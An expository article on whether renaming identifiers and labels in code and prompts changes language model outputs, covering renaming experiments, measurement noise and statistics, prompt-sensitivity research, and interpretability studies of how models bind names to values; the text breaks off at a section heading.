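# Do labels and identifier names in instructions change what language models do?

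## What a label or identifier is to a language model

Programs, specifications and prompts for large language models contain many names that their writers could have chosen differently. Some are identifiers, the names a programmer gives to variables, functions, actions or objects. Others are labels, which are words or symbols that mark a category, an answer option, a data field, a tool, a role or a section of a prompt. Changing one of these names often leaves the task the same, but it can change what a language model produces. Researchers study this effect by giving a model the same problem with two sets of names and comparing the results.

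Here is one short Python function, written twice.

```python
def count_overdue(due_dates, today):
    overdue = 0
    for due_date in due_dates:
        if due_date < today:
            overdue = overdue + 1
    return overdue
```

```python
def func1(var1, var2):
    var3 = 0
    for var4 in var1:
        if var4 < var2:
            var3 = var3 + 1
    return var3
```

Both versions count the items in a list that are smaller than a given value. A compiler or interpreter uses the names only to keep track of which value is which, so the two versions perform the same steps and return the same result. Deissenboeck and Pizka (2006) point out in *Concise and consistent naming* that an identifier is technically just an alias for a memory address. They found that identifiers made up 33% of the lexical units and about 72% of the characters in the source code of Eclipse, a large Java development tool.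 Most of the text of such a program could therefore be changed without affecting what the program does.

A language model receives that text with the names in it, and the two functions above are two different inputs.

### From text to output

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. Capitals and spaces matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all be different tokens.

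Compilers also split code into tokens, but they follow the grammar of the programming language. The expression `x+1` always gives three tokens, with or without spaces. A language model's tokenizer splits text using statistics from a large body of text, so it may split an identifier where no programmer would. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits `sortedLst` into three pieces but `sorted_lst` into two. So even changing only the casing style of a name changes the model's input.

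What happens next is a loop, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, lay out step by step. The tokenizer turns each token into an index number. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each number and passes the vectors through the layers of a neural network. Out comes a probability for every token that could follow. In their illustration, the words "So long and thanks for" give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. At each step it computes

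P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

the probability of token number *i* given all the tokens before it, both those of the prompt and those the model has already produced.

The formula explains why a name can matter. `count_overdue` appears at the top of its function, so it is part of the context for the rest of the code and for any answer about the code. Changing the name therefore changes the context on which every later probability depends. The formula doesn't show how much the probabilities will change. If the top token's probability falls from 0.44 to 0.41 but is still the highest, a system that always takes the most probable token will produce the same output. If another token becomes more probable, the output changes at that point, and everything after it may change too, because the new token becomes part of the context.

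Many systems sample the next token, drawing it at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors more probable tokens. At temperature *T*, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the original ratio raised to the power 1/*T*. In the example, "all" is 1.33 times as probable as "the" at temperature 1 and 1.78 times as probable at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing "all" approaches 1. Because of sampling, two runs of an identical prompt can differ, so a single pair of outputs is weak evidence about the effect of renaming.

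A label can also be the model's output. To classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" by sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin give the model a text that ends in "is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Renaming the categories changes both the prompt and the tokens being compared.

A prompt can also teach a model what a name means. Suppose a prompt shows several customer messages, with each refund request marked `K4` and each complaint about delivery marked `K9`, and then presents a new message. The model may well give the new message the right code, though `K4` had no connection with refunds before. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model picks up the task from the examples in the prompt, which change the activity inside the network but not its weights, the numbers set by training. Jurafsky and Martin note that the model loses whatever it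 picked up this way when the conversation ends.

### Pointing and describing

Most names both refer to something and describe it. A name refers because the same string marks the same thing wherever it occurs, and it describes because it consists of words that already have a meaning. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), whose Face/Off experiments rename identifiers in code, call these the nominal and the descriptive role. In the earlier example, `K4` only refers, whereas `overdue` also describes, using a word that appears in a model's training text near invoices, library books and late fees.

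A name can fail to refer to the right thing even when nothing else is wrong with it. In one of the code translations that Li and colleagues collected, the model named a function `comb` and later referred to it as `combin`. Either name would have worked if the model had used it throughout. People make a related mistake when they use one name for two things. Deissenboeck and Pizka found that programmers use `file` both for an open file and for the name of a file.

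Names can be more or less descriptive. Deissenboeck and Pizka give the example of a function called `p`, whose purpose is hard to guess even though its code is neat. The name `transformation` would help a little, since it rules out printing to the screen. With the name `permutation`, the reader would only have to check that the code does what the name suggests.

Consistent renaming replaces a name everywhere it occurs. This changes the description the name gives but not what the name refers to, so the program or problem keeps its formal meaning. Logicians call this alpha-renaming, and *Names Don't Matter* (2026) defines it exactly. The definition divides the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens (such as the bound variables of a program or the atomic propositions of a logical formula) and tokens with a fixed identity. An alpha-renaming is a one-to-one mapping that permutes the interchangeable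 tokens and leaves the others unchanged. Applying it to both a problem and its correct answer produces an equivalent problem with an equivalent answer.

The mapping must be one-to-one. If `due_date` and `today` both became `var2`, the function above would test whether `var2` is smaller than itself, and it would always return zero. The mapping must also cover both the question and the answer. When Shen and colleagues asked models to complete a renamed function, they had to make the automatic tests call the function by its new name, or correct completions would have failed.

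Some names in a program can't be changed freely. Some programs look up a function at run time from a string that contains its name, and these programs break if the function is renamed but the string is not updated. The names of library functions also have to match the library. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their main experiments to names that the code snippet itself defines.

### What experimenters put in a name's place

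"Renaming" covers quite different interventions, and the choice of replacement decides what an experiment can show. The table applies the usual ones to `count_overdue`.

| Replacement | Example | What happens to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `tally_late` | Much the same meaning, in other words |
| Neutral placeholder | `func1` | Gone, except for the kind of thing named |
| Random string | `x7qk2vd9` | Gone, with an unfamiliar run of tokens in its place |
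| Names shuffled among themselves | `today` | The same words as before, attached to the wrong things |
| Misleading name | `find_latest` | A false description replaces the true one |

Replacing a name with a synonym is the mildest change and works as a control. If `tally_late` alters a model's answers about as much as `func1` does, the loss of meaning cannot fully explain the effect. Synonyms are hard to pick, though, and an automatic choice will sometimes add associations that the original lacked. Shen and colleagues chose theirs by using CodeBERT, an older model of code, to look for similar internal representations.

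Placeholders and random strings both remove a name's meaning, but a placeholder such as `func1` is a form that programmers really use, and it still shows that the thing is a function. A random string such as `oe4yqk4cit2maq7t`, an example from *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), doesn't show this and breaks into many odd tokens. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses look-alike names built from nearly identical characters. A compiler can easily tell these names apart, but they may make it harder for a model to track which name refers to which thing. They also remove the description, so a drop in accuracy could have either cause.

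Shuffled and misleading names introduce a wrong meaning. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers. The shuffled version swaps the function's name, `mean_absolute_deviation`, with that of a local variable, `mean`. The misleading version takes its names from an unrelated program, so the function becomes `even_odd_count`. Only such replacements allow a test for a directional effect, in which the output moves towards what the new name suggests, because a name like `func1` suggests nothing in particular.

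Studies use the terms differently. What Wang and colleagues call "shuffling" could turn `bubble_sort` into `aes_encryption`, which counts as a misleading name under the definitions here because it belongs to a quite different program. Some misleading names are also more misleading than others. Le and colleagues assign names that contradict the code, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. Shen and colleagues take names from another program chosen at random and do not check that it differs in meaning, so a few of their misleading names may be nearly accurate.

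How much information renaming variables removes depends on the original code. Changing `n` to `var1`, for example, removes very little. Le and colleagues compared two collections of test programs and found that the median variable name had about eight characters in ClassEval, which resembles ordinary application code, and about two in LiveCodeBench, which comes from programming contests.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

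Given how the input works, renaming probably changes a model's output at least sometimes. Li and colleagues tested nine code models from the Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. The models always took the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain any difference in output. For the largest Qwen model, the result flipped between correct and incorrect in 6.09% of the cases where a rewrite had altered the input. That figure averages over changes in casing and spacing.

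Changing identifiers can change a model's individual answers without having much effect on its overall accuracy. In the same experiments, Li and colleagues tried six rules that changed only the casing of identifiers. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy changed by between −0.85 and +0.32 percentage points, because the answers that became wrong were mostly offset by others that became right. Whether an effect is large enough to matter also depends on the use. A programmer choosing variable names can ignore a one-point shift, but a shift of that size could change the ranking of two models that score one point apart on a benchmark.

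Names are often good evidence of what code does. In ordinary programs a function called `bubble_sort` nearly always sorts, so it makes sense for a model to use the name. A drop in accuracy after renaming therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model never understood the code. Shen and colleagues argue that models give names too much weight, but they also call learning the link between names and behaviour "expected and often beneficial". They point to research on human programmers, who find certain defects faster when names are descriptive and form wrong first impressions when familiar cues mislead them.

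The effect of renaming has to be interpreted differently depending on whether the rest of the input settles the answer. Given the list 3, 5, 9 and the value 6, the opening function returns 2 under any names, so if renaming changes a model's prediction of the output, at least one of its two predictions is wrong. But a good description of what the function is for can change with the names. "It counts overdue items" is a good answer for the first version, but "It counts the values below a threshold" is a good answer after renaming, because neither a person nor a model could tell from `var1` that the values are due dates. A lower score on this question shows only that the lost information was useful. Le and colleagues build their study around this contrast and test both summaries of what a program is for and predictions of its output.

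The hardest cases lie in between, where the names suggest one thing but a careful reading of the code shows another. A model that follows the names in these cases makes an error. Renaming experiments do not measure how often such conflicts arise outside the laboratory, and Shen and colleagues say explicitly that their misleading names are a stress test. Missing names are easier to find in practice, for instance in code that someone has deliberately obscured or recovered from a compiled program.

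### Where renaming stops

A rewording counts as a renaming only if it adds no facts or instructions. Changing the label `refund` to `money_back` renames a category, but changing it to `refund_only_if_within_30_days` also adds a rule. If a model then sorts messages differently, it may simply be following that rule.

Adding code to a prompt can change a model's accuracy even when the code does nothing. To test the names of library functions, Shen and colleagues had to insert a line that gave each function a new local name. As a control, they inserted a similar but useless block of code and left the names unchanged. The useless block alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at judging whether a description matched a piece of code from 78.27% to 64.00%. The three other models they tested each lost less than one point. Without that control, researchers might have attributed the whole drop for GPT-3.5-turbo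 to the names.

In code, checking whether a new name changes the program is fairly mechanical, since one can run both versions or compare their structure. Prompts in ordinary language have no interpreter, but one can replace the name with an arbitrary symbol and see whether the rest of the prompt still determines the right answer. If a prompt defines two categories in full sentences, the task is the same whether they are called `A` and `B` or `K4` and `K9`. If a prompt just asks for "positive" or "negative", those two words are the only statement of what the categories mean, so replacing them with arbitrary symbols, without examples or definitions, leaves no correct answer to score. Field names are often borderline cases. `date` and `date_iso8601` can mark the same field, but the second also specifies a format, so it is partly an instruction unless the prompt states that format elsewhere.

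## How to tell a naming effect from noise

Once a researcher has checked that the new names add no facts or instructions, the naming effect is easy to define. The researcher gives a model *N* problems in two versions and scores every answer. If *s*ᵢ(old) is the score on problem *i* with the original names and *s*ᵢ(new) the score with the replacements, then

naming effect = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*s*ᵢ(new) − *s*ᵢ(old)].

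The score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it could also be the answer's length or whether the model chose a certain tool. Many answers can change even when the effect is near zero, as happened in Li and colleagues' casing experiments.

### What a controlled swap shows

Only the names differ between the two versions, so any difference in the average beyond chance comes from the renaming. Comparing existing programs that have good names with others that have bad names would not support this conclusion, because programmers who choose good names may also write simpler code.

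Swapping one name for another can show that names matter, but not which property of the names made the difference. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment in which replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the apparent moral preferences of GPT models. The labels clearly mattered, but "(A)" differs from "Case 1" in its punctuation, its length and its association with multiple-choice exams. Lin explains that a study can have internal validity, meaning that the manipulation caused the change, but lack construct validity, meaning that the manipulation represents the variable the researcher had in mind.

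Replacing `count_overdue` with `x7qk2vd9` changes at least four things. The new name has no meaning, the model has rarely or never seen it, it probably takes more tokens, and it breaks any match with a copy of the program in the training data. Separating these takes extra conditions:

- **Meaning.** Shuffle the program's own names among themselves and compare the result with synonyms. Both changes use ordinary words and break a memorised match, so the main difference left between them is meaning.
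- **Familiarity.** Compare a common placeholder such as `func1` with a random string of the same number of tokens.
- **Token count.** Compare spellings of one name that the tokenizer splits differently, for example in two casing styles.
- **Memorised match.** Repeat the renaming on problems written after the model's training data ends. If accuracy falls only on the older problems, and the two sets are equally hard, memorisation is the likely cause.

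### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions about code. It gets 160 right (80%) with the original names and 144 right (72%) after renaming, a drop of 8 points. Thirty answers went from right to wrong, 14 went from wrong to right, and 156 kept the same score.

The 200 questions are a sample of all the questions the researcher could have asked, and another sample would probably give a different drop. A paired 95% confidence interval estimates this uncertainty from the change on each question, which is −1 for 30 questions, +1 for 14 and 0 for the rest. The variance of these changes is 44/200 − 0.08² = 0.2136. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 3.3 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the 8-point drop, which is 8 ± 6.4 points, or 1.6 to 14.4.

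An unpaired interval treats the two scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions. It adds the variances of the two scores, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.3616, which gives 8 ± 8.3 points. This interval includes zero, so a researcher using it would conclude that renaming may have had no effect. But the unpaired method ignores the fact that a question that is hard under one set of names is usually hard under the other. Subtracting question by question removes that shared difficulty.

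Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares pairs of models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. At about 50% accuracy, an unpaired test can detect a difference as small as about 11 points, and a paired test about 8. Pairing and averaging over repeated runs together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from "80% before, 72% after" alone, because they also need to know how many answers changed in each direction.

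### The noise floor

Suppose the researcher now reruns the original prompts unchanged. This time the model gets 158 right, with 12 answers going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. So 22 answers changed with the same names, half the 44 that changed after renaming, and attributing all 44 to the names would overstate their effect.

Rerun noise balances out in the average over many runs, because two runs of the same prompt are interchangeable. It can produce a drop in a single comparison, but not one that persists across repeats. The interval of 1.6 to 14.4 points already allows for this noise, because each answer in the example came from a single run.

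Repeating the runs narrows the interval. The changes between the two identical runs have a variance of 22/200 = 0.11, about half the total of 0.2136. If the renamed prompts are equally noisy, five runs of each version would reduce the margin from 6.4 points to about 4.9. More runs cannot reduce it below about 4.5 points, because renaming affects some questions more than others and there are only 200 questions.

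Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how far repeated runs can narrow the confidence interval on ordinary benchmark scores, using 16 models and 99 programming problems. For the median model, repetition could narrow it by at most 14%. Two or three runs were still enough to estimate how much of the noise came from reruns and how much from the choice of problems. Repeats should help more in a renaming study, which compares paired results, because Wang finds that rerun noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons.

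Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), accuracy varied over 20 identical runs at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The differences are usually tiny, but one can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal probabilities.

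The noise floor depends heavily on the task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tool-calling tasks ten times at temperature zero on two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests coding agents on web development, 11.5% of 980 tasks had a different result in the second of two runs, also at temperature zero. Agents take many steps, which probably gives a small early difference more room to grow. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports an estimated effect that changed from +23.3 points to −9.3 when the same experiment was repeated.

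Researchers therefore have to measure the noise floor for the models and tasks they are testing. *DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how models count objects in images, measured it before comparing any results. Three repeats of every model and condition gave a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points, so two single runs had to differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 0.70, or 1.93 points, to count as different. The standard deviation for individual models ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 points for Kimi K3 in another.

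### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Renaming is one of many ways to change a prompt while asking for the same thing, and researchers disagree about how much such changes matter in general. The best-known evidence that they matter a lot comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the words of field labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" and varied only capitals, separators, spacing and list numbering. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and recorded the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread across Llama 2 and Falcon models was 7.5 points, and the largest reported for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

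The effects had no consistent direction. On one task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%, but on another, putting "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals raised it from 37.2% to 44.1%. A spread is also a poor guide to the effect of a typical change, because it compares the highest and lowest accuracy and can only grow as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues also measured single changes, such as replacing one separator. When they required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of these changes moved accuracy by five points or more, compared with 11% when they checked which of the allowed answers the model gave the highest probability.

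Accuracy also misses some kinds of instability. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question scores zero, and so does a model that gives a different wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that needs no correct answers. It takes *N* prompts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that ask for the same thing, and the response *y*ⱼ that the model gives to each prompt *x*ⱼ. It then compares how probable each response is under its own prompt and under the others:

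ψ = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) |log [P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)]|,

where *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in *y*ⱼ. The index is the average of ψ over many such sets, and it is zero if swapping the prompts never changes the probabilities. In tests of eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters, changes of template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing generally had the largest effect on open-ended ones. Because the index uses probabilities, it can be well above zero even when the model writes the same answer every time, so a high value doesn't mean that a user would notice anything.

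Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, and scored most of the answers in two ways. The first used an older method, either log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model write a full answer, or rule-based matching of the written text. In the second, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one.

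On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable. Its average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same ranking every time. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule-based scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and the two methods gave nearly the same correlation, 0.959 and 0.965. The instability therefore came from overly strict rules rather than from rule-based scoring in general.

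This result has limits. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues changed both how they obtained the answer and how they marked it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the ranking correlation among the open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Average scores were stable, but verdicts on individual questions often differed between templates. When people marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond. Rerun noise may explain some of this. The study also didn't rename identifiers, so it gives a reason to distrust strict scoring in a renaming experiment but no estimate of the naming effect.

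Later work on newer models supports part of the argument. Chen and colleagues reworded their tool-calling requests in four ways, one of which put neutral labels around the request. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 80% and 82% throughout, and the two Llama models' scores were just as steady, although some tasks changed between pass and fail.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found larger effects when they tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on multiple-choice questions. Typos, altered spacing and similar damage to words lowered scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered scores by 1.2 points or less for seven of the eight models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5. These figures overstate the typical effect because they take the worst result in a group of changes for each benchmark. Each result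 comes from a single run, so the worst one will tend to be low partly by chance. Still, the gap between paraphrases and damaged words suggests that replacing a name with a synonym could have quite a different effect from replacing it with a garbled string.

Researchers also disagree about which models are most sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither more parameters nor instruction tuning reliably reduced sensitivity, but adding just one worked example to the prompt almost always did. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 50 open models with a different index and found that size, fine-tuning and worked examples all reduced it.

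### Questions without a right answer

A model's answers have less room to vary when questions have fixed correct answers. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared objective questions with questions about opinions and values, using three datasets of each kind and models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They changed each prompt in several ways and calculated the share of versions that got the most common answer, so a value of 1 means the answer never changed. The average was 0.849 for objective questions and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values.

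| Change to the prompt | Objective | Belief-style |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Two rows cover changes similar to renaming. Replacing words with near-synonyms changed few answers to either kind of question, whereas replacing the labels A to D with numbers, Roman numerals or other symbols changed more. Kamal and colleagues translated the new symbols back to the old letters before comparing answers, so a change of notation alone did not count as a different answer. They ran the models at temperature zero and attributed the changes to the prompts, but any remaining variation between identical runs would also lower these values.

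Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the size of such effects with that of an effect researchers want to measure. They had 13 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, answer personality questionnaires in the role of five people. For each person and statement, they wrote five equivalent versions each of the role description, the task instruction, the statement and the option symbols, and combined them into 5⁴ = 625 prompts. For example, one set of option symbols was 1 to 5 and another was x1 to x5.

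On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test with a five-point scale, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. In most models, changing the option symbols or the task instruction shifted the answers more than rewording the role or the statement did. Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, these supposedly irrelevant choices explained more of the variation on some statements than the identity of the person did. Schwager and colleagues tested only small models. They read the answers from token probabilities, the kind of method Hua and colleagues criticise, and acknowledge that written answers might give a different result.

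A lack of change can be mistaken for robustness. In one study, changing some parts of the prompt had almost no effect on Llama 3.2 1B, and the researchers attributed this to the model failing to process those parts at all. Similarly, finding no effect in a renaming study means little if the model can't do the task under any names.

The measured effect of a prompt also depends on what is scored. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance and reruns of the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and reruns explained 34%. Some of the prompts added real instructions, such as a creative role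 to play, so the 36% is not an estimate of how much results vary between prompts that say the same thing in different words.

### Checks for a credible renaming study

A credible study runs the same problems with the original and replacement names, repeats both versions of each prompt, and reports how many answers changed in each direction. It also tries several replacement names of each type. With a single replacement, even 10,000 problems would only give a precise estimate of that one name's effect, and the name might be an odd choice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows a similar problem with models that judge answers. Confidence intervals that ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt are too narrow, and the error gets worse with more data.

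Scoring should accept any answer with the right meaning. If a researcher renames the category `refund` to `K4` and the model answers "K4 (refund request)", a strict matcher may count a correct answer as wrong, and only in the renamed version. A model judge can solve this but adds its own noise. The judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judging prompts led GPT-4.1 mini to prefer the same response on only seven of ten questions. The new names could also affect the judge, so it is safer to translate them back before judging.

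Testing many names or models also makes false alarms more likely. If 20 independent renamings have no effect, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 64%. One correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the worked example, a drop as large as 8 points would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time if renaming had no average effect. That is significant at the 5% level, but if the researcher had tried five replacement names and reported only the worst, the corrected threshold would be 1% and the drop would not be significant.

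A fall in accuracy alone does not show that a misleading name steers the model toward the answer it suggests. To test for this directional effect, the researcher writes down in advance which answer each misleading name suggests, then counts how often the model gives that answer under the misleading name and under a neutral one. If the misleading name increases all kinds of wrong answers equally, it has made the model less accurate without steering it toward the suggested answer.

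## How a name acts inside the model

Counting a model's answers can show that a misleading name changes them, but not how. For models with published weights, researchers can record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see how the output changes. They have used this method to trace how models use a name both to refer to a thing and to describe it.

### From a name to the next token

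Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Suppose a prompt contains the function `count_overdue` and ends with the words "This function counts the". A tokenizer might split the name into the tokens `count`, `_over` and `due`. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The embedding of `due` is the same in every prompt, whatever the name refers to.

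Each layer then adds to the vector at every token position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, or the hidden state. One part of the layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. The other part consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. From the hidden state at each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, and gives position *j* the weight

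*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*),

where *d* is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over the same positions. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values. If only two positions mattered and their scores *q*·*k*/√*d* were 3 and 1, the head would give the first a weight of 88% and the second 12%.

In the example, an early layer can combine `_over` and `due`, and a later layer can copy the result to the final "the". At that position, the model multiplies the hidden state by a table of output weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Information copied from this name, unlike information from `func1`, can raise the logit of "overdue". If that logit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, "overdue" becomes about 2.7 times as probable relative to every other token.

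At each position, the model can't attend to later text, so order matters. A function's name in the first line can affect the hidden state at every later position. If a prompt uses the code `K4` ten times and explains it at the end, the explanation can't change the hidden states at those ten uses, although the model can still use it when answering.

### Tying a name to its value

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which hidden states affect the output. They run a model on two prompts, copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

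Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked for one person's city. To answer, the model has to keep Bob together with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the vectors of a person and a country that belong together. For person *e* and country *a* in pair number *k*, the hidden states would be

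Γ_E(*e*, *k*) = *f*_E(*e*) + *b*_E(*k*) and Γ_A(*a*, *k*) = *f*_A(*a*) + *b*_A(*k*).

The *f* terms represent the words, and the *b* terms are the tags, which depend only on the pair.

They estimated the difference between the two pairs' tags from 500 samples and used it to swap the tags on the two countries, leaving the words unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second, because the model now favoured the other person's city. Swapping the tags on the people had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%, as expected if the model matches people to countries by their tags. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing. In a version with three people, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the people task's own tags and 33% by chance. Since these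 tags don't depend on what a word means, a model could in principle bind `var1` to its value just as it binds `due_date`.

Models have more trouble with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 20 groups in the style of "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The models could locate the first and last groups by position, but could only roughly locate those in the middle. In Gemma 2 2B, position explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour for the middle groups, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups.

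Two further mechanisms compensated for this. When asked what Ann loves, the model can use the word "Ann" to find the right group (the lexical mechanism). When asked who loves pie, it can use a direct pointer to "Ann". It needs the pointer because "Ann" comes before "pie", so the hidden state at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched Gemma's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

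The lexical mechanism depends on which name is used, even when the name's meaning is irrelevant. Its matching may become less reliable if a program contains twenty nearly identical names, like those in Le and colleagues' experiments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used clearly different words, so they didn't test this.

Program variables add another difficulty, because one variable can take its value from another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs of 17 lines. A program might contain `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` among irrelevant assignments, and the model then had to give the value of `z`. All the variables were single letters, so the names described nothing. The trained model was right more than 99.9% of the time.

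The researchers ran a second version of each program with a different starting number and copied hidden states from it into the original run to trace the value. Where the copied state carried the value, the model's output changed to the new number. In programs that the model couldn't solve by reading an early line, the value moved from one assignment to the next across successive layers, then to the end of the query. Variable names and numbers occupied largely separate parts of the hidden state. Swapping only the number part changed the output as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87.08%.

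Midway through training, before it learned this method, the model often gave the number from the first or second line, which was right about 56% of the time. The final model still used the first-line shortcut where it worked and overrode it where it didn't. Correct answers on easy programs are therefore poor evidence that a model is tracking the variables.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a much larger model, Llama 3 70B. They showed it two sequences of arbitrary words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, then asked it to complete a third made of new words. It was right 95% of the time. Attention heads in early layers marked each word with its role, A or B, according to which other word it matched. Heads in middle layers predicted the role that should come next, and heads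 in later layers retrieved the word that filled this role in the current sequence. When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling unimportant heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when nearly all of them were disabled.

The roles were not perfectly abstract, however, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about which words filled them. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others when the logical form is the same. It could also let a name's meaning affect a task that only requires the name to point to something, though they did not test that.

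### What a familiar word brings with it

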